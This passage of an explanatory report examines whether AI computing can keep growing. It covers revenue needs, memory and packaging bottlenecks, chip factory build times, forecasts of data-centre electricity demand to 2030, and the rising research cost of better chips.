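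If companies spend $1 trillion a year on equipment that lasts five years, they will eventually have to replace $1 trillion of it every year. As a rough estimate, AI therefore has to bring in at least that much annually, plus the cost of electricity, staff and interest. Anthropic and OpenAI had about $72 billion of annualised revenue between them in the first half of 2026. If it triples every year, it will pass $1 trillion in late 2028, and if it doubles, in early 2030. The industry also has other income, such as the extra advertising Meta sells by using AI. Revenue growth therefore makes spending of $1 trillion a year look affordable, but revenue would have to keep growing extraordinarily fast to support $6 trillion.

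### Packaging, memory and new factories

Manufacturing capacity limits how many AI chips a company can buy, however much money it has. An AI chip needs processor silicon made with an advanced process, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging, which mounts the silicon and memory side by side on a shared base with very fine wiring. Epoch AI estimated what share of the world's 2025 output of each went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

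| Component | World output in 2025, allowing for production delays | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | about $32 billion | over 90% |
| TSMC's advanced packaging, known as CoWoS | about 600,000 wafers | over 90% |
| Processor silicon of the 3- to 5-nanometre generations | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% |

The analysts estimated these shares from the number of chips each designer sold. They worked out how much silicon, memory and packaging those chips needed, added what went into defective and unsold chips, and divided the totals by their estimates of world output.

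Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks in 2025. AI chips' large share of high-bandwidth memory does not by itself prove a shortage, because few other products use it and AI chips would take most of it even during a glut. The rise in the price of high-bandwidth memory between 2023 and 2025 is better evidence. The International Energy Agency expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*).

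Phones and PCs use most of the advanced silicon, but AI companies can outbid their makers for it. If AI chips had taken all of the 2025 output, the four designers would have had about eight times as much silicon as they used that year. If their use grew 1.6-fold each year, it would reach that level in about four and a half years. Processor silicon could therefore become a bottleneck around 2030 unless TSMC expands quickly, and phone makers would run short much sooner.

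TSMC's monthly packaging capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. Packaging needs less precise equipment than making the silicon, and TSMC could put some of it in existing buildings, including a display-panel factory it bought in 2024.

A new factory for processor silicon or DRAM usually takes two to four years to build and bring into production. TSMC started building its first factory in Arizona in April 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Its first factory in Japan took from April 2022 to December 2024. By contrast, companies have built the largest AI data centres in under two years, according to Epoch AI. Chipmakers therefore have to estimate demand before their customers have chosen sites for the data centres.

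This is a much slower response than Naik described in 2014. He wrote that the chip industry catches up within six months when its book-to-bill ratio is as high as 1.4. A ratio of 1.4 means that customers order $140 of chips for every $100 shipped.

Six months is too short to build a factory, so manufacturers presumably caught up mostly by using existing ones more. A factory that normally runs at 70% of capacity can raise output by 43% by running at full capacity. But in the AI boom, demand grows by a similar amount every year, and spare capacity can absorb such an increase only once. Naik also noted that specialized chips for mining the cryptocurrency Litecoin were about to ship within two years of its launch. This is good evidence that companies can design a new chip quickly, but those chips used only a tiny part of the world's factory space.

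Naik's finding still applies to short bursts of demand when factories have spare capacity. Even then, filling a new order takes roughly 16 weeks, the time between making the processor silicon and shipping the finished chip.

### Is there enough electricity?

AI computing used tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, about as much as New York State at its peak, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). That was only a few per cent of American electricity consumption. Ritchie estimates in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that AI used about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025.

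Individual sites are growing much faster than the electricity system around them. Epoch AI reports that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The record computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year, so computing capacity per watt at the largest sites has risen by about 43% a year (3.3 / 2.3).

Forecasts of data centres' electricity demand in 2030 vary widely. The IEA expects all data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours, up from 485 in 2025, with AI-focused ones tripling their use. Ritchie writes that AI-focused data centres would then use about half of the total, which works out to an average of about 54 gigawatts. By contrast, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, cites RAND research in which AI data centres need up to 327 gigawatts.

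| Forecast for 2030 | Power | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, central projection | about 54 GW | Average use by AI-focused data centres worldwide |
| Ostrovsky, if the trend continues | 100 GW | AI data centres in the United States |
| McKinsey, quoted by The Information | 156 GW | Data-centre demand |
| RAND, quoted by ITU | up to 327 GW | Power capacity for AI data centres worldwide |

Some of the range comes from definitions, since data centres seldom use all the capacity they have. But the forecasts also imply very different growth in computing:

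- On the IEA's projection, electricity use grows 25% a year. If each watt supports 43% more computing every year, capacity grows about 1.8-fold a year.
- ITU gives a demand of about 21 gigawatts for 2025, so RAND's highest figure implies growth of 73% a year. Capacity then grows about 2.5-fold a year.

Continuing the recent growth in AI computing until 2030 would therefore take about as much power as in the highest forecast. The IEA considers the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely than it did in 2025, because of bottlenecks in energy equipment and chipmaking.

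The strongest reason to expect companies to find enough power is that electricity is cheap compared with the chips. Nvidia's chief executive has said that a gigawatt of AI capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run it constantly for five years costs about $4.4 billion. Doubling the electricity price would raise the combined cost by only 8%, so AI companies can outbid almost anyone for power.

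Getting electricity quickly is a bigger problem for data centres than its price. They often wait a long time for a connection to the grid, so many developers plan to generate their own electricity from natural gas. xAI used gas turbines to start up a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days. This is harder to do on a large scale, because orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025 and manufacturers are short of capacity. On-site plants also need spare turbines for repairs and sudden changes in demand, and the IEA calculates that developers have to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs. It expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power for data centres by 2030.

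The existing grid could supply more data centres if they used less power at peak times. Power companies build enough capacity for the few hottest or coldest hours of the year, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that if American data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%, the grid could supply another 76 gigawatts. That cut equals switching off completely for 22 hours a year. Owners dislike leaving expensive chips idle, but they lose far more by waiting a year for a grid connection.

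### The rising cost of better chips

So far these calculations have assumed that price-performance keeps improving at its recent rate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, studied how much research such improvements take. They describe growth as a product:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

Moore's law roughly held for decades, so the growth rate on the left changed little. Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher therefore contributed less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. (The number of researchers is research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, so it also reflects equipment and other costs.)

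The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the paper, reports that research productivity is falling by 6.8% a year. At that rate it halves about every ten years, so the industry has to double its research effort each decade to keep growing at the same percentage rate.

The economy cannot keep doubling the number of chip researchers every decade forever, and progress in transistor density has already slowed. If density doubles only every seven years, as imec predicts, the same number of researchers would produce less than a third of the old growth rate. But density differs from price-performance, and the study's measure leaves out gains from matrix circuits and low-precision arithmetic.

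Factories have become more expensive as well. A leading chip factory cost about $1.5 billion in the mid-1990s. In 2024 TSMC planned to spend more than $65 billion on three in Arizona, or about $22 billion each. The cost per factory therefore grew by nearly 10% a year, not adjusted for inflation or factory size. If it had doubled every four years, as predicted by an old rule of thumb called Rock's law (after the investor Arthur Rock), a factory would now cost well over $200 billion.

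The cost per chip matters more than the cost of the factory. A $22 billion factory that makes 30,000 wafers a month for five years produces 1.8 million wafers, so the manufacturer has to earn about $12,000 per wafer to recover the cost of the factory, before paying for materials, wages or research. Only companies with enormous sales can fill such a factory, which helps explain why TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced processor silicon.

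AI could make up for some of the decline in research productivity. If AI tools doubled the output of every chip researcher, they would cancel about ten years of decline at the historical rate. The best-documented gains so far are much smaller. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and test changes to computer code, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to Google's machines, which freed up 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. That share of the AI chips Google owned at the end of 2025 would be about 35,000 H100-equivalents, as much as a fair-sized data centre. But it is a single gain of under 1%, while price-performance has been improving by 49% a year.

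There seems to be no public measurement from 2026 of how much AI tools have reduced the total cost or time of developing a chip. AI systems have improved so much since AlphaEvolve that its results are probably a poor guide to what they can do now. AI can help soonest with chip design, because engineers can test a circuit in software within hours. A new way of making transistors or memory needs months of trials in a factory, and a better chip design doesn't shorten the two to four years it takes to build a factory.
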